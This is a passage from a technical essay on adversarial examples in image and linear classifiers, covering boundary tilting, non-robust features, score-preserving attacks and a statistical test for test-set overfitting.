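Tanay and Griffin dispute the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that tiny changes to many pixels add up. They reply that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the effect of the attack does not grow relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and added a little noise to both sets. An SVM had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the digits had length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

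That result is convincing for enlarged images, where the new pixels repeat the old ones. In general, though, the score grows in proportion to n only if the pixels' contributions mostly have the same sign. If they largely cancel, the score grows more like √n, and an attack that changes every pixel to push the score in the same direction becomes more effective in high dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin think the weights that Goodfellow and colleagues found so puzzling resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, much like the weights of a nearest-centroid classifier. They add that the perturbation is plainly visible, unlike those that fool deep networks on photographs, so the linear example may not explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

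Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out a problem with explaining adversarial examples by overfitting. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another with a different architecture or different training data, and the two models often agree on the wrong answer. When they attacked a deep digit classifier and passed the results to a simple linear one, the linear model gave the same wrong class in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. Such agreement would be hard to explain if each model's errors came from its own accidental overfitting. An attack on an ensemble of twelve separately initialised networks still produced an error rate of 91.1%, so the weakness was not limited to one network, and averaging did not remove it.

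The disagreement later narrowed. Goodfellow and colleagues had described a linear model as responding to whatever signal best matches its weights, even when other signals are much larger, and called this "accidental steganography". *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) accepts the phrase as a fairly accurate description of deliberate tilting. In the paper's experiment, researchers tilted the first layer of a four-layer network that reads house numbers. Test accuracy was 92.0% before and after, but the altered network became extremely vulnerable to faint perturbations. Tilting can therefore coexist with accuracy in a non-linear model, but the researchers introduced it deliberately, and ordinary training might not produce it.

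### Directions that people ignore and labels follow

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the main rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that the directions an attacker exploits carry real information about the label that people happen not to use. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation δ within a given radius for each input can make the average of y·f(x + δ) zero or negative.

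Their central experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a target class and perturbed the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 to make a standard network output that class. Then they relabelled the image as the target class. To a person, almost all of the new training set looks mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

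| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence because every visible dog in that training set has the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify nearly every ordinary dog. The network instead learned something from the perturbations that also holds for new photographs. Directions that only fitted accidents of the sample should not have helped, so Ilyas and colleagues treat the result as evidence against boundary tilting.

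They also analyse a simple model in which the classes are normal distributions with averages μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The most accurate rule is the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. Σ⁻¹ divides by variance, so a feature whose average differs little between the classes can still get a large weight if it varies even less within each class. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability to adversarial perturbations is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction.

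Suppose, for example, that "shape" averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while "texture" averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The nearest-centroid classifier relies almost wholly on shape and has an error of 16%. The most accurate classifier weights texture 80 times as heavily as shape and has an error of 1.3%. Its boundary is at about 86° to the nearest-centroid boundary. On an average input, a perturbation of 0.063 is enough to change its prediction, compared with about 1 for the nearest-centroid classifier.

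In Tanay and Griffin's scheme, this is type 1, not type 2, because the best available classifier is itself strongly tilted. They accept that type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. In both accounts, the boundary tilts toward directions of low variance, but they differ over whether this tilt improves accuracy on new data. For deep networks, the relabelling experiment shows that at least part of the tilt does improve it.

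Overfitting may still explain the rest. Vilucchio and colleagues show that limited training data can misalign a linear model even when the data form a round cloud, and Ilyas and colleagues say that their results do not exclude other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by checking whether an attack on one network also shifted the outputs of four others, trained identically from different random starts. They inferred that an attack that did so had manipulated features of the data, and they called any other attack a bug of that one network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used features.

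They also cropped, flipped and recoloured the attacked images, as in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but images designed not to fool other networks returned to their original label 86% of the time. The inference assumes that networks trained from different starts learn similar boundaries. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp division between bugs and features.

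Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain the relabelling result differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features so that their interference with the target adds up. On this view, training on attacked images works because the perturbations contain mixed combinations of useful features, and no hidden "cat" pattern in the photographs is needed. In small artificial models, they found that more overlap made models more vulnerable. They could not vary the overlap directly in a real network, and they note that researchers still have no agreed explanation.

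### Which boundary is the true one?

If non-robust features do predict labels, "true boundary" becomes ambiguous. It could mean the boundary that best fits the labels in the data, or the boundary at which people start to assign a different label.

In the shape and texture example, moving an average input at (1, 0.05) by 0.1 straight toward the most accurate classifier's boundary leaves shape at about 1 and lowers texture to −0.05. An input drawn from the data with these values would belong to the other class with odds of about 400 to 1. If the true label is the more likely class given the data, it has changed, and the classifier is right to change its output. The learned and true boundaries then coincide, so no label-preserving attack exists. If the true label is instead what people judge from shape alone, the learned boundary is at 89° to the true one, and the same perturbation is a label-preserving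 attack that barely affects the true margin.

Ilyas and colleagues lean toward the first view. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because standard training doesn't favour the features people use over equally predictive ones. Their position is strongest where the true label doesn't depend on human perception. For example, a medical scan may be labelled with a diagnosis that nobody can see in the image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes predictive patterns in medical images that look like noise to people.

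But the 400-to-1 odds apply only to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the data. Texture predicted the class because the two were correlated in that data, and an attacker who edits only the texture breaks the correlation. Such features are also unreliable on some natural images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robustly trained models outperform standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models there.

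People have no answer for most possible inputs, so human judgement cannot supply a true label for all of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of that class. Much of that region looks like noise, which a person would call neither a cat nor a dog. People can usually still label a photograph after a small perturbation, so human judgement is a more workable standard for these images. But when people cannot read the label off the image, as with medical scans, a perturbation they don't notice may still remove real evidence.

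## How often an attack that must keep the true label can succeed

An attacker who wants to be sure of preserving the true label can use only perturbations parallel to the true boundary. When the labelling rule is known and both boundaries are flat, simple geometry shows how much larger this restriction makes the perturbation needed to cross the learned boundary. The distribution of the data then determines how often an attack succeeds.

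### Moving parallel to the true boundary

Let u and v again be the learned and true normals, both of length 1, so that

u = cos θ · v + sin θ · n,

where n is perpendicular to v and also has length 1. A score-preserving attack δ has no component along v, so it changes the learned margin only through n. The best choice of length ε is −εn, which lowers the learned margin by ε sin θ. A score-preserving attack therefore needs a length of

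m / sin θ

to reach the learned boundary, compared with m for the steepest attack.

The peach at (1, 0.5) has a learned margin of 1, and sin θ is 0.8, so the attacker has to lower redness by 1/0.8 = 1.25. A score-preserving attack must be 1.5% longer than the steepest attack when θ is 80°, 41% longer at 45°, and nearly six times as long at 10°. At 0° no score-preserving attack exists.

The restriction also helps the attacker, because a perturbation parallel to the true boundary can't cross it. Suppose the angle between the boundaries is 80° and a point has a learned margin of 3 and a true margin of 0.4. The steepest attack crosses the true boundary before it reaches the learned one, but a parallel perturbation of length 3.05 fools the model and leaves the true margin at 0.4.

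### Spending some of the true margin

An attacker who has to keep only the label, and not the score, can move part of the way toward the true boundary. Shi and Ding provide a formula that covers this case. They define a "strong" adversarial example as one whose perturbation has length at most ε and moves the point by at most k along the signal direction, which in their setting is the true normal. The learned margin can then fall by at most

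β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ,

where β is the smaller of k and ε cos θ. With k = 0, this is ε sin θ, the score-preserving case. Once k reaches ε cos θ, the cap no longer matters and the attacker can use the steepest attack.

Shi and Ding use the same cap, k, for every input. A strong attack can therefore change the true label of a point that lies closer than k to the true boundary, and the cap rules out some label-preserving attacks on points further away. Setting k to each point's own true margin gives the limit for label-preserving attacks. For example, at an angle of 10° and a radius of 1, a label-preserving attack on a point with a true margin of 0.5 can lower the learned margin by up to 0.64, while a score-preserving attack can lower it by at most 0.17.

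Vilucchio and colleagues nevertheless require the score to stay the same, partly because their labels can be random. If the true rule gives only a probability, such as a 70% chance that a peach is ripe, there is no single label to preserve, but keeping the score the same keeps the probability at 70%.

### The condition under other norms

Their existence condition covers a whole family of norms. Let w and w* be the learned and true weight vectors, with both boundaries through the origin. A score-preserving attack of radius ε can bring x to the learned boundary if and only if

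ε · min over μ of ‖w − μw*‖ ≥ |w·x|.

The norm on the left is the dual of the attacker's norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the maximum and sum norms are duals of each other. The minimum is the distance from w to the line through w*. In the Euclidean case this distance is ‖w‖ sin θ, so the condition reduces to ε sin θ ≥ m.

Under the maximum norm, the restriction can increase the radius an attack needs even at 90°. In the earlier example, w = (1, 2), w* = (2, −1), and the point (2, 3) has a learned score of 8. The unrestricted attack needs a radius of 2.67. An attack that preserves the true score must lower the second feature twice as much as the first. This lowers the learned score by only 2.5 per unit of radius, so the attack needs a radius of 3.2. Under the Euclidean norm, both attacks need a radius of 3.58.

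The inputs that satisfy the condition form a band around the learned boundary, which in the Euclidean case extends ε sin θ on each side. The band's width depends on the true boundary's direction but not its position. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest narrowing the band by aligning the model with the truth or by penalising the dual norm of the weights. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't narrow the band, because the score shrinks too, so the penalty helps only if it changes the direction of w.

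### Three error rates

Vilucchio and colleagues compare three error rates:

- Standard robust error allows any perturbation within the radius.
- *Score-preserving robust error* is the share of points that the model gets wrong under some score-preserving perturbation.
- *Score-preserving boundary error* counts only those points that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Both robust errors include points that were already misclassified, because an attacker can leave them unchanged. Score-preserving robust error is therefore the ordinary error plus the score-preserving boundary error. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) splits standard robust error in the same way.

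A related quantity is the probability that a score-preserving attack can change the model's output at all, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the data are normally distributed around the origin with standard deviation σ in every direction. A point's signed distance from the learned boundary is then also normal with standard deviation σ, and the attack works when that distance is less than ε sin θ. The probability is

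2Φ(ε sin θ/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a radius of half a standard deviation, this gives about 38% at 80°, 28% at 45° and 7% at 10°. If the spread differs between directions, σ becomes the standard deviation along the learned normal, so a boundary tilted toward low-variance directions is easier to attack at the same angle.

The table gives error rates for the same round cloud and radius, with labels that follow the true rule exactly. It also covers an attacker who only has to keep the true label unchanged.

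| θ | Ordinary error | Score-preserving robust error | Label-preserving robust error | Standard robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 1° | 0.6% | 1.0% | 26% | 38% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 9.7% | 30% | 38% |
| 45° | 25% | 41% | 47% | 48% |
| 80° | 44% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

At 0°, the model has learned the true rule perfectly, so every perturbation that changes its output also changes the true label. The standard definition still counts these perturbations as errors, which gives a robust error of 38%. At 80°, the robust error is nearly the same whichever definition is used.

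The jump in the label-preserving column between 0° and 1° shows how much stricter it is to preserve the score than only the label. When the boundaries almost coincide, about half of the nearby points still reach the learned boundary slightly before the true one. An attacker who knows both boundaries can stop in the gap between them. At 1°, this gap is less than 0.02 standard deviations wide at a distance of one standard deviation from where the boundaries cross. The attacked point is therefore almost on the true boundary, where people looking at a real image might disagree about its label. Score-preserving error excludes these borderline attacks, along with some clearer label-preserving ones.

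Vilucchio and colleagues also prove an identity for noiseless labels and normally distributed data. In the Euclidean case, score-preserving robust error at radius ε equals standard robust error at radius ε sin θ. A score-preserving attack of length ε lowers every point's learned margin by the same amount as a steepest attack of length ε sin θ, so the two attacks produce errors on the same points. For example, at 10° the 9.7% in the table is also the standard robust error at a radius of about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers who know the angle can therefore read the score-preserving error off a standard robustness curve. The identity also implies that score-preserving robust error is at least sin θ times standard robust error at the same radius.

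### What dimension does

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is a sum of d products, each around 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The products largely cancel, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. With 500 dimensions this is 0.045, which corresponds to an angle of about 87° or 93°. Roughly 95% of random pairs are between 85° and 95° apart.

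In high dimensions, the boundary of a linear model that has learned nothing is therefore almost orthogonal to the true one, and it may remain so if the model is trained on too little data. But the rule that the error rate on a round cloud of data is θ/π holds in any number of dimensions, so a model that is accurate on such data still has a small angle between its boundary and the true one.

The share of inputs an attack can change also depends on the dimension d. Vilucchio and colleagues scale each feature to have variance 1/d, which gives a typical input a length of 1. A fixed radius ε is then a fixed fraction of that length, but it equals ε√d standard deviations in any one direction. At an angle of 60° and a radius of 0.1, a score-preserving attack can change the output for 22% of inputs in 10 dimensions, 61% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. At any fixed angle above zero, the share approaches 100%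 as d grows. If the radius were a fixed number of standard deviations, the share would not depend on d.

For a model trained on as many examples as it has features, they find that a score-preserving attack flips half of the labels at a radius of around 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 500 features, that radius is about 4.5% of the length of a typical input.

The same scaling makes small angles costly in Shi and Ding's experiments. They generated artificial images of 19 by 19 pixels, or 361 features, in which only the centre pixel differed between the classes. Its average was μ in one class and −μ in the other, and every pixel had normal noise with standard deviation 1. They trained a linear SVM on 4,000 images, tested it on 1,000 and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The measured error rates agreed closely with their formulas. For μ = 2, a radius of 5.7 and a cap of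 0.6 on movement along the signal direction, the formulas give:

| θ | Ordinary error | Error under strong attacks | Error under unrestricted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.3% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 10° | 2.4% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 20° | 3.0% | 73% | over 99.9% |

These data form two separated clouds, so a modest tilt reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. It greatly increases the error under strong attacks, because the radius is large in high dimensions and the attacker can move the full radius in directions the cap doesn't restrict. The error under strong attacks approaches its lowest possible value only if the angle shrinks faster than 1/√d, while the ordinary error does so if the angle shrinks to zero at any rate.

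Unrestricted attacks defeat even the ideal classifier here because the attack radius is greater than 4, the distance between the class averages. An attacker can therefore turn an average member of one class into an average member of the other. Shi and Ding conclude that robustness to unrestricted attacks is often the wrong goal, since it would require a classifier to ignore real changes of class.

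They also tried a simple defence: keeping the SVM's ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero. This brought the strong error close to that of the ideal classifier. The defence failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all the pixels, even though rotating the axes turns one problem into the other. It had worked in the first case because it relied on only a few pixels mattering, which was true there.

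### What more data does

With limited data, some angle remains between the learned and true boundaries. Vilucchio and colleagues divide it into a part that a better training method could remove and a part that remains even for the best possible estimator, because the examples don't contain enough information to determine the true direction exactly.

The size of the second part depends on α, the number of training examples per feature. With abundant data, the best estimator's ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/α. When the data form a round cloud, this error is proportional to the angle, so doubling the data roughly halves the angle. The angle never reaches zero at a finite α, so Vilucchio and colleagues call score-preserving attacks irreducible. They limit this claim to true weights that can take any value in a continuous range. If the weights are known to be sparse or to come from a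 short list of values, a model may recover them exactly once α passes a threshold.

In their calculations and simulations, more data reduced all three error rates. With very little data, the two robust errors were equal, as expected when the boundaries are nearly orthogonal. With more data, score-preserving robust error fell faster than standard robust error, because the effective radius in the identity, ε sin θ, shrinks with the angle. Standard robust error can't fall below that of the true rule, which is 38% in the first table.

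Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found a similar floor for linear models trained adversarially, that is, on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss. In their simulations with two normally distributed classes, ordinary error and standard robust error both fell as the number of examples per feature grew, and the robust error approached the lowest value any classifier could achieve. This value is usually above zero, so a model can have a high standard robust error even when more data or better training would barely help.

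### When fitting the data exactly hurts

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) earlier used the same restriction as Vilucchio and colleagues in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They required perturbations to be orthogonal to the true weights, which guarantees that the true label is preserved. They then asked whether fitting the training data exactly makes a model less robust, even when the data contain no errors.

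They started with linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Let the true weight vector have length 1 and the features be independent with variance 1. Let A be the error in the learned weights along the true direction, and B the length of the part perpendicular to it. An attacker with Euclidean radius ε can exploit only B, and the average squared error under attack is

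A² + (1 + ε²)B² + εB√(8(A² + B²)/π).

Suppose there are twice as many features as training examples. In high dimensions, the exact fit with the smallest weights has a component of 0.5 along the true direction and 0.5 across it, so A and B are both 0.5. The squared error is 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 under an attack with ε = 0.4. Shrinking all the weights by a fifth raises A to 0.6 and lowers B to 0.4. This raises the error without an attack slightly, to 0.52, but lowers the error under attack to 0.73. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, can therefore improve robustness even when it doesn't improve ordinary accuracy.

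In this example, the angle stays at 45°. Regression benefits from smaller weights because the size of the prediction matters, but a classifier uses only the sign of the score, so a penalty helps only if it improves the direction of the weights.

Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label, using adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 under the maximum norm. Models trained until they had the widest possible margin on the perturbed examples had higher ordinary and robust errors than models with a ridge penalty. Stopping training early also helped. The researchers suggest that widening the smallest margin forces the model to put weight on many irrelevant features because high-dimensional training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another. Their simulations support this explanation but don't prove it.

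Unrestricted perturbations of this size move about 8% of the perturbed training examples across the true boundary, which makes their labels wrong. The overfitting persisted when the researchers allowed only score-preserving perturbations, so these wrong labels were not its main cause. Flipping a moderate share of the training labels even improved the unpenalised model, because the model could no longer reach the widest-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave better results.

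Training on score-preserving perturbations is a useful experimental control but not a practical defence, because it requires knowing the true direction. Donhauser and colleagues point out that in noiseless regression, such training would recover the true weights.

### Adversarial training and surplus features

On a round cloud with noiseless labels, a smaller angle lowers ordinary error and both kinds of robust error, so there is no trade-off between them. Adversarial training can then help only by finding a better direction from the same data. Tanner and colleagues found that, when all features are alike and data are plentiful, every form of adversarial training they considered led to the same performance. The form of training matters when features differ in variance and vulnerability. A model can then be defended in some directions without losing accuracy, but defending it in others makes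 it less accurate.

Vilucchio and colleagues also studied overparameterisation, which here means giving a classifier more features than it needs. In their model, d hidden variables determine the label. The classifier sees p features, which are the hidden variables with noise added and, when p is larger than d, extra features of pure noise. The noise in each feature becomes weaker as p grows. The attacker can change the hidden variables but not the noise, so it can't exploit any weight the classifier puts on the pure-noise features, as it could if it were able to alter the features directly.

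The ridge penalty and the strength of adversarial training were tuned for each setting. As the number of features grew over the simulated range, standard robust error and score-preserving boundary error stayed about constant or rose slightly, while score-preserving robust error fell. Score-preserving robust error could fall without a drop in boundary error because boundary error leaves out points that the model already misclassified. Extra features reduced ordinary error by more than they increased the number of correct answers an attacker could overturn. No single number of features was best for every amount of data.

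Vilucchio and colleagues state a proposition that both score-preserving trends reverse in the limit of extremely many features. It assumes logistic loss, noiseless labels and Euclidean perturbations. In this limit, the learned score becomes uncorrelated with the true score, and ordinary error approaches 50%. Boundary error then falls only because the model classifies fewer inputs correctly before the attack.

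This proposition seems to conflict with the paper's definition of the model. A strong ridge penalty makes the weights learned by logistic regression proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With two training examples per hidden variable, as noise features are added, the correlation between the learned and true scores settles at about 0.75 and ordinary error at about 23%. The predicted reversal is therefore doubtful, although the simulated trends don't depend on it.

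The simulated trends also appeared in a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Vilucchio and colleagues kept the same flat labelling rule, with 1,000 hidden variables, and increased the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000. Under score-preserving attacks with a Euclidean radius of 0.05, boundary error rose and total robust error fell, while standard robust error rose.

Another test used images of handwritten digits and clothing, with labels from a linear classifier that the researchers had fitted to transformed versions of the images. This gave an exact true boundary, which human labels don't provide, so the experiment tests the theory on realistic inputs but not on a realistic labelling rule. Boundary error again rose with the number of features, but score-preserving robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data.

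## An orthogonal boundary in 500 dimensions and a test for overfitting

Werpachowski and colleagues also created data with a known true boundary. They mainly wanted to know whether image classifiers had overfitted to their test sets, but one of their examples shows what an attack does when the learned and true boundaries are almost orthogonal.

A test set consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate a model's error on new data. The estimate is reliable only if the model doesn't depend on the test set. But researchers reuse the same benchmark test sets for years and keep the designs that score well on them. A design may then suit quirks of those examples, so that its error on them is lower than its error on new data. A fresh test set would reveal this overfitting, but one from exactly the same source is rarely available, and even a careful reconstruction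 tends to differ slightly. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needs only the original test set and adversarial examples made from it.

### Two linear models

In the artificial data, each input has 500 coordinates, and its label is the sign of the first, x₁. The other 499 are noise. Half of the inputs come from a normal distribution centred at x₁ = 1 and half from one centred at x₁ = −1, both with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4, in every direction. The researchers cut off the part of each distribution on the wrong side of zero, along with a strip of width 0.025 on either side of the true boundary, so the labels contain no noise. The two centres are so close together compared with the spread that the data are almost a single round cloud cut in half. A typical input has a length of about 500.

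The researchers apply a steepest attack of fixed length ε to each correctly classified point. They leave a point where it was if the attack would change its true label, or if the model already misclassifies it. Every perturbation they keep therefore preserves the true label, whether or not it fools the model.

The researchers trained two linear classifiers. The *ordinary model* fitted its 500 training points perfectly, and the researchers tested it on 10,000 separate points. The *penalised model* simulates a bad design choice, such as an unsuitable architecture. During training, a penalty of 10,000 times the square of the first weight discouraged this model from using x₁, the only informative coordinate. The researchers tested it on 1,000 points, half of which they had also used for training.

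The penalised model still labelled all of its training points correctly. Even without x₁, a linear classifier has 499 weights and a constant, enough to fit almost any labelling of 500 points. The model had memorised noise, so its true error was about 50%. Its expected test error is only about 25%, because it correctly labels the memorised half of the test set and about half of the rest.

### The same attack at two angles

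Werpachowski and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 to 100 and measured the *adversarial error*, the share of points that the model misclassifies after the attack. For the ordinary model, adversarial error changed a lot with ε but fell back toward the ordinary test error at the largest values. For the penalised model, it rose to nearly 100%. They explain that the penalised model's boundary is almost orthogonal to the true one, so the perturbations run parallel to the true boundary and almost never change the true label.

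Arithmetic supports this explanation. An attack of length ε moves x₁ by ε cos θ. With ε = 100 and θ = 60°, x₁ moves by 50, and about 97% of inputs are within 50 of the true boundary. With θ = 89°, x₁ moves by only 1.7, which is enough to change the true label of about 6% of inputs.

The researchers don't report either model's angle, so 60° and 89° are illustrative values. For comparison, a model that averaged 500 training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, would have an angle of about 51° on these data. The table below gives calculated values for inputs the model has not trained on.

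| ε | Labels the attack would change at 60° | Adversarial error at 60° | Labels the attack would change at 89° | Adversarial error at 89° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 49% | 0.6% | 67% |
| 30 | 50% | 61% | 1.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 74% | 53% | 3% | 97% |
| 100 | 97% | 36% | 6% | 97% |

As perturbations get longer, adversarial error at 60° first rises because more points come within reach of the learned boundary, then falls because the researchers have to discard more perturbations. At 89°, they discard few perturbations of any length.

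The rate falls from 61% to 36% because every perturbation has the full length ε, and the researchers discard any that changes the true label, even when a shorter one would have fooled the model without changing it. The fall doesn't mean that the 60° model resists strong attacks better than weak ones. An attacker who could choose the length for each point, up to 100, would succeed on about half of all inputs. Adding the points that the model already gets wrong gives an adversarial error of 83%.

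Raw adversarial error therefore depends on both fragility (how close the inputs lie to the learned boundary) and misalignment between the learned and true boundaries. For example, an adversarial error of 61% could come from either a 60° model attacked with ε = 30 or an 89° model attacked with ε of about 6.5.

A high share of label-preserving attacks is not a good sign for the model either. In this experiment, such attacks are most successful against the model that learned nothing useful. The data form a nearly round cloud, so ordinary error is about θ/π, and a model with an almost orthogonal boundary does little better than guessing.

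### Correcting for the attack

To detect overfitting, Werpachowski and colleagues turn the raw adversarial error into an estimate of ordinary error. Suppose a machine sorts four equally common kinds of peach, A, B, C and D. All are ripe, but the machine labels only D unripe, so its true error is 25%. An attack turns every C into a D and changes nothing else. Half of the peaches are now D, so the adversarial error is 50%. But D is now twice as common as before, so each error on a D should count only half, which brings the corrected error back to 25%.

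In general, let p(x) be the density of the original data at x, which measures how common inputs like x are, and let q(x) be the density after the attack. An error at x gets the weight

h(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Let g(x) be the point to which the attack moves x, and let L(x) be 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. With n test points, the *adversarial risk estimate* is

(1/n) · Σ L(g(xᵢ)) · h(g(xᵢ)).

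If the model is independent of the test set, the expected value of this estimate is the true error. An attacked point has density q, and the weight p/q cancels it:

∫ L(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) · p(x) dx = true error.

Both of the attack's restrictions matter for this result. The attack never changes a true label, so the original label is still correct for scoring the attacked point. It also leaves misclassified points in place, so every input on which the model errs is at least as common after the attack as before. No weight therefore exceeds 1, and the formula never divides by zero where the model makes errors.

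Because the weights are at most 1, the estimate also varies no more across independent test sets than the ordinary test error does. An accurate model makes few errors on a test set, so its measured error is noisy. The attack produces more errors, each with a smaller weight. In theory, it would be best to sample only inputs the model gets wrong, but setting the right weight would require knowing the true error in advance.

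The estimate behaves differently when the model depends on the test set. Suppose a developer adjusted the peach machine until it got all four test peaches, A, B, C and C, right. The test error is zero. The attack turns both Cs into Ds, which the developer never checked. The machine gets both wrong, and each error counts half, so the estimate is 25%.

The gap between 25% and zero suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it. A random set of four peaches contains no D about 32% of the time, even if the developer has never seen the test set. Deciding whether a gap is too large to be a coincidence requires a statistical test.

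### From a gap to a p-value

Werpachowski and colleagues subtract each test point's ordinary error, L(xᵢ), from its weighted error after the attack. The average of these differences, D, is the gap between the two estimates. If the model and test set are independent, the expected value of D is zero.

The *p-value* here is the smallest significance level at which the test would reject independence, so a value near zero is strong evidence of dependence. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences and U the width of the range in which they can lie, which is 2 in general. The p-value is

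p = min{ 1, 3 · exp[ −n · (s² + 3U|D| − s√(s² + 6U|D|)) / (9U²) ] }.

This formula comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

The formula gives conservative p-values. With 1,000 test points and s = 0.3, a gap of ten percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but a gap of two points gives a p-value of 1. A large p-value can therefore mean either that the model is independent of the test set or that the gap is too small for the test to detect.

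The researchers also considered a simpler test, which calculates a separate confidence interval for each estimate and checks whether the intervals overlap. Comparing the estimates point by point is more sensitive because both estimates come from the same test points, so much of their random variation cancels in the difference.

Another version averages the differences over several training runs of the same design. Separate runs make some of their mistakes on different points, so averaging reduces the noise while keeping any dependence that the runs share. This version tests for dependence in the design itself, including the training procedure and its settings. It can't show whether someone picked a run because it happened to score well on the test set.

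### Why the attack must be neither too short nor too long

The test reliably detected the penalised model's overfitting for ε between 10 and 50, which is 2% to 10% of a typical input's length. It usually failed when ε was 5 or below. At ε = 6, the average p-value for a single run was 0.60, while averaging over 100 runs before applying the test gave 0.12. For the ordinary model, the average p-value stayed close to 1, although some runs gave values as low as 0.5.

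A very short attack changes too little for the test to be useful. With ε = 0.1, the attack can fool the penalised model on fewer than 0.2% of inputs, because the rest are too far from the model's boundary. Nearly all points keep the same classification and a weight close to 1, so the two estimates hardly differ. Training also tends to push memorised points away from the learned boundary, making them harder for the attack to reach.

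A very long attack fools the model often, but the resulting errors barely count. In this experiment, only one other point can end up at the same place as x′, namely the point x that the attack moves there. The weight of a successful adversarial example is therefore p(x′)/(p(x) + p(x′)). For a point with learned margin m, it is approximately

1 / (1 + exp[ε(ε − 2m)/1000]).

With m = 15, the weight is 0.55 at ε = 20, 0.27 at ε = 50 and 0.0009 at ε = 100. The attack at ε = 100 moves the point so far from the centre of the cloud that the original distribution almost never produces anything like it. Points that the model already misclassified keep almost their full weight, so the adversarial risk estimate returns to the ordinary test error. With no gap between the two, the test detects no overfitting at ε = 100, even though the penalised model misclassifies nearly every attacked point.

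The limits of this range are not sharp. In one run, the point-by-point comparison still rejected independence at ε = 75, although the simpler test did not.

Even within the range, the estimate rises above the penalised model's test error but stays below its true error of 50%. The method can detect that a test score is too good, but it can't be used to work out what the score should have been.

### Shifted photographs

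The method requires the ratio between the densities at the original and attacked points. The researchers had a formula for the density of the artificial data, but nobody has one for photographs, so they couldn't use the gradient attack on image classifiers. Instead, they shifted each photograph by a few pixels, assuming that this changes neither the correct label nor how likely the photograph is to occur.

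Under this assumption, we can calculate the weight just by counting. If the attack moves k other images onto x, and all of them are as likely as x, then x becomes 1 + k times as common, so its weight is 1/(1 + k). The attack moves at least one other image onto any successful adversarial example, so the weight of such an example is at most one half.

Werpachowski and colleagues applied this to two well-known networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, using ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Both networks take a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle of a photograph whose shorter side measures 256. Moving the square shifts the image without filling in any missing pixels. The researchers allowed shifts of up to five pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 120 alternatives to the original. The photographs allow shifts of up to 16 pixels, but calculating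 a weight requires checking which images could have been shifted to produce the attacked one, and where else the attack might have sent them. This can involve shifts of up to 15 pixels, three times the attack's limit.

For each correctly classified photograph, the main version of the attack used the shift that produced the most confident mistake. If no shift caused a mistake, the attack left the photograph unchanged.

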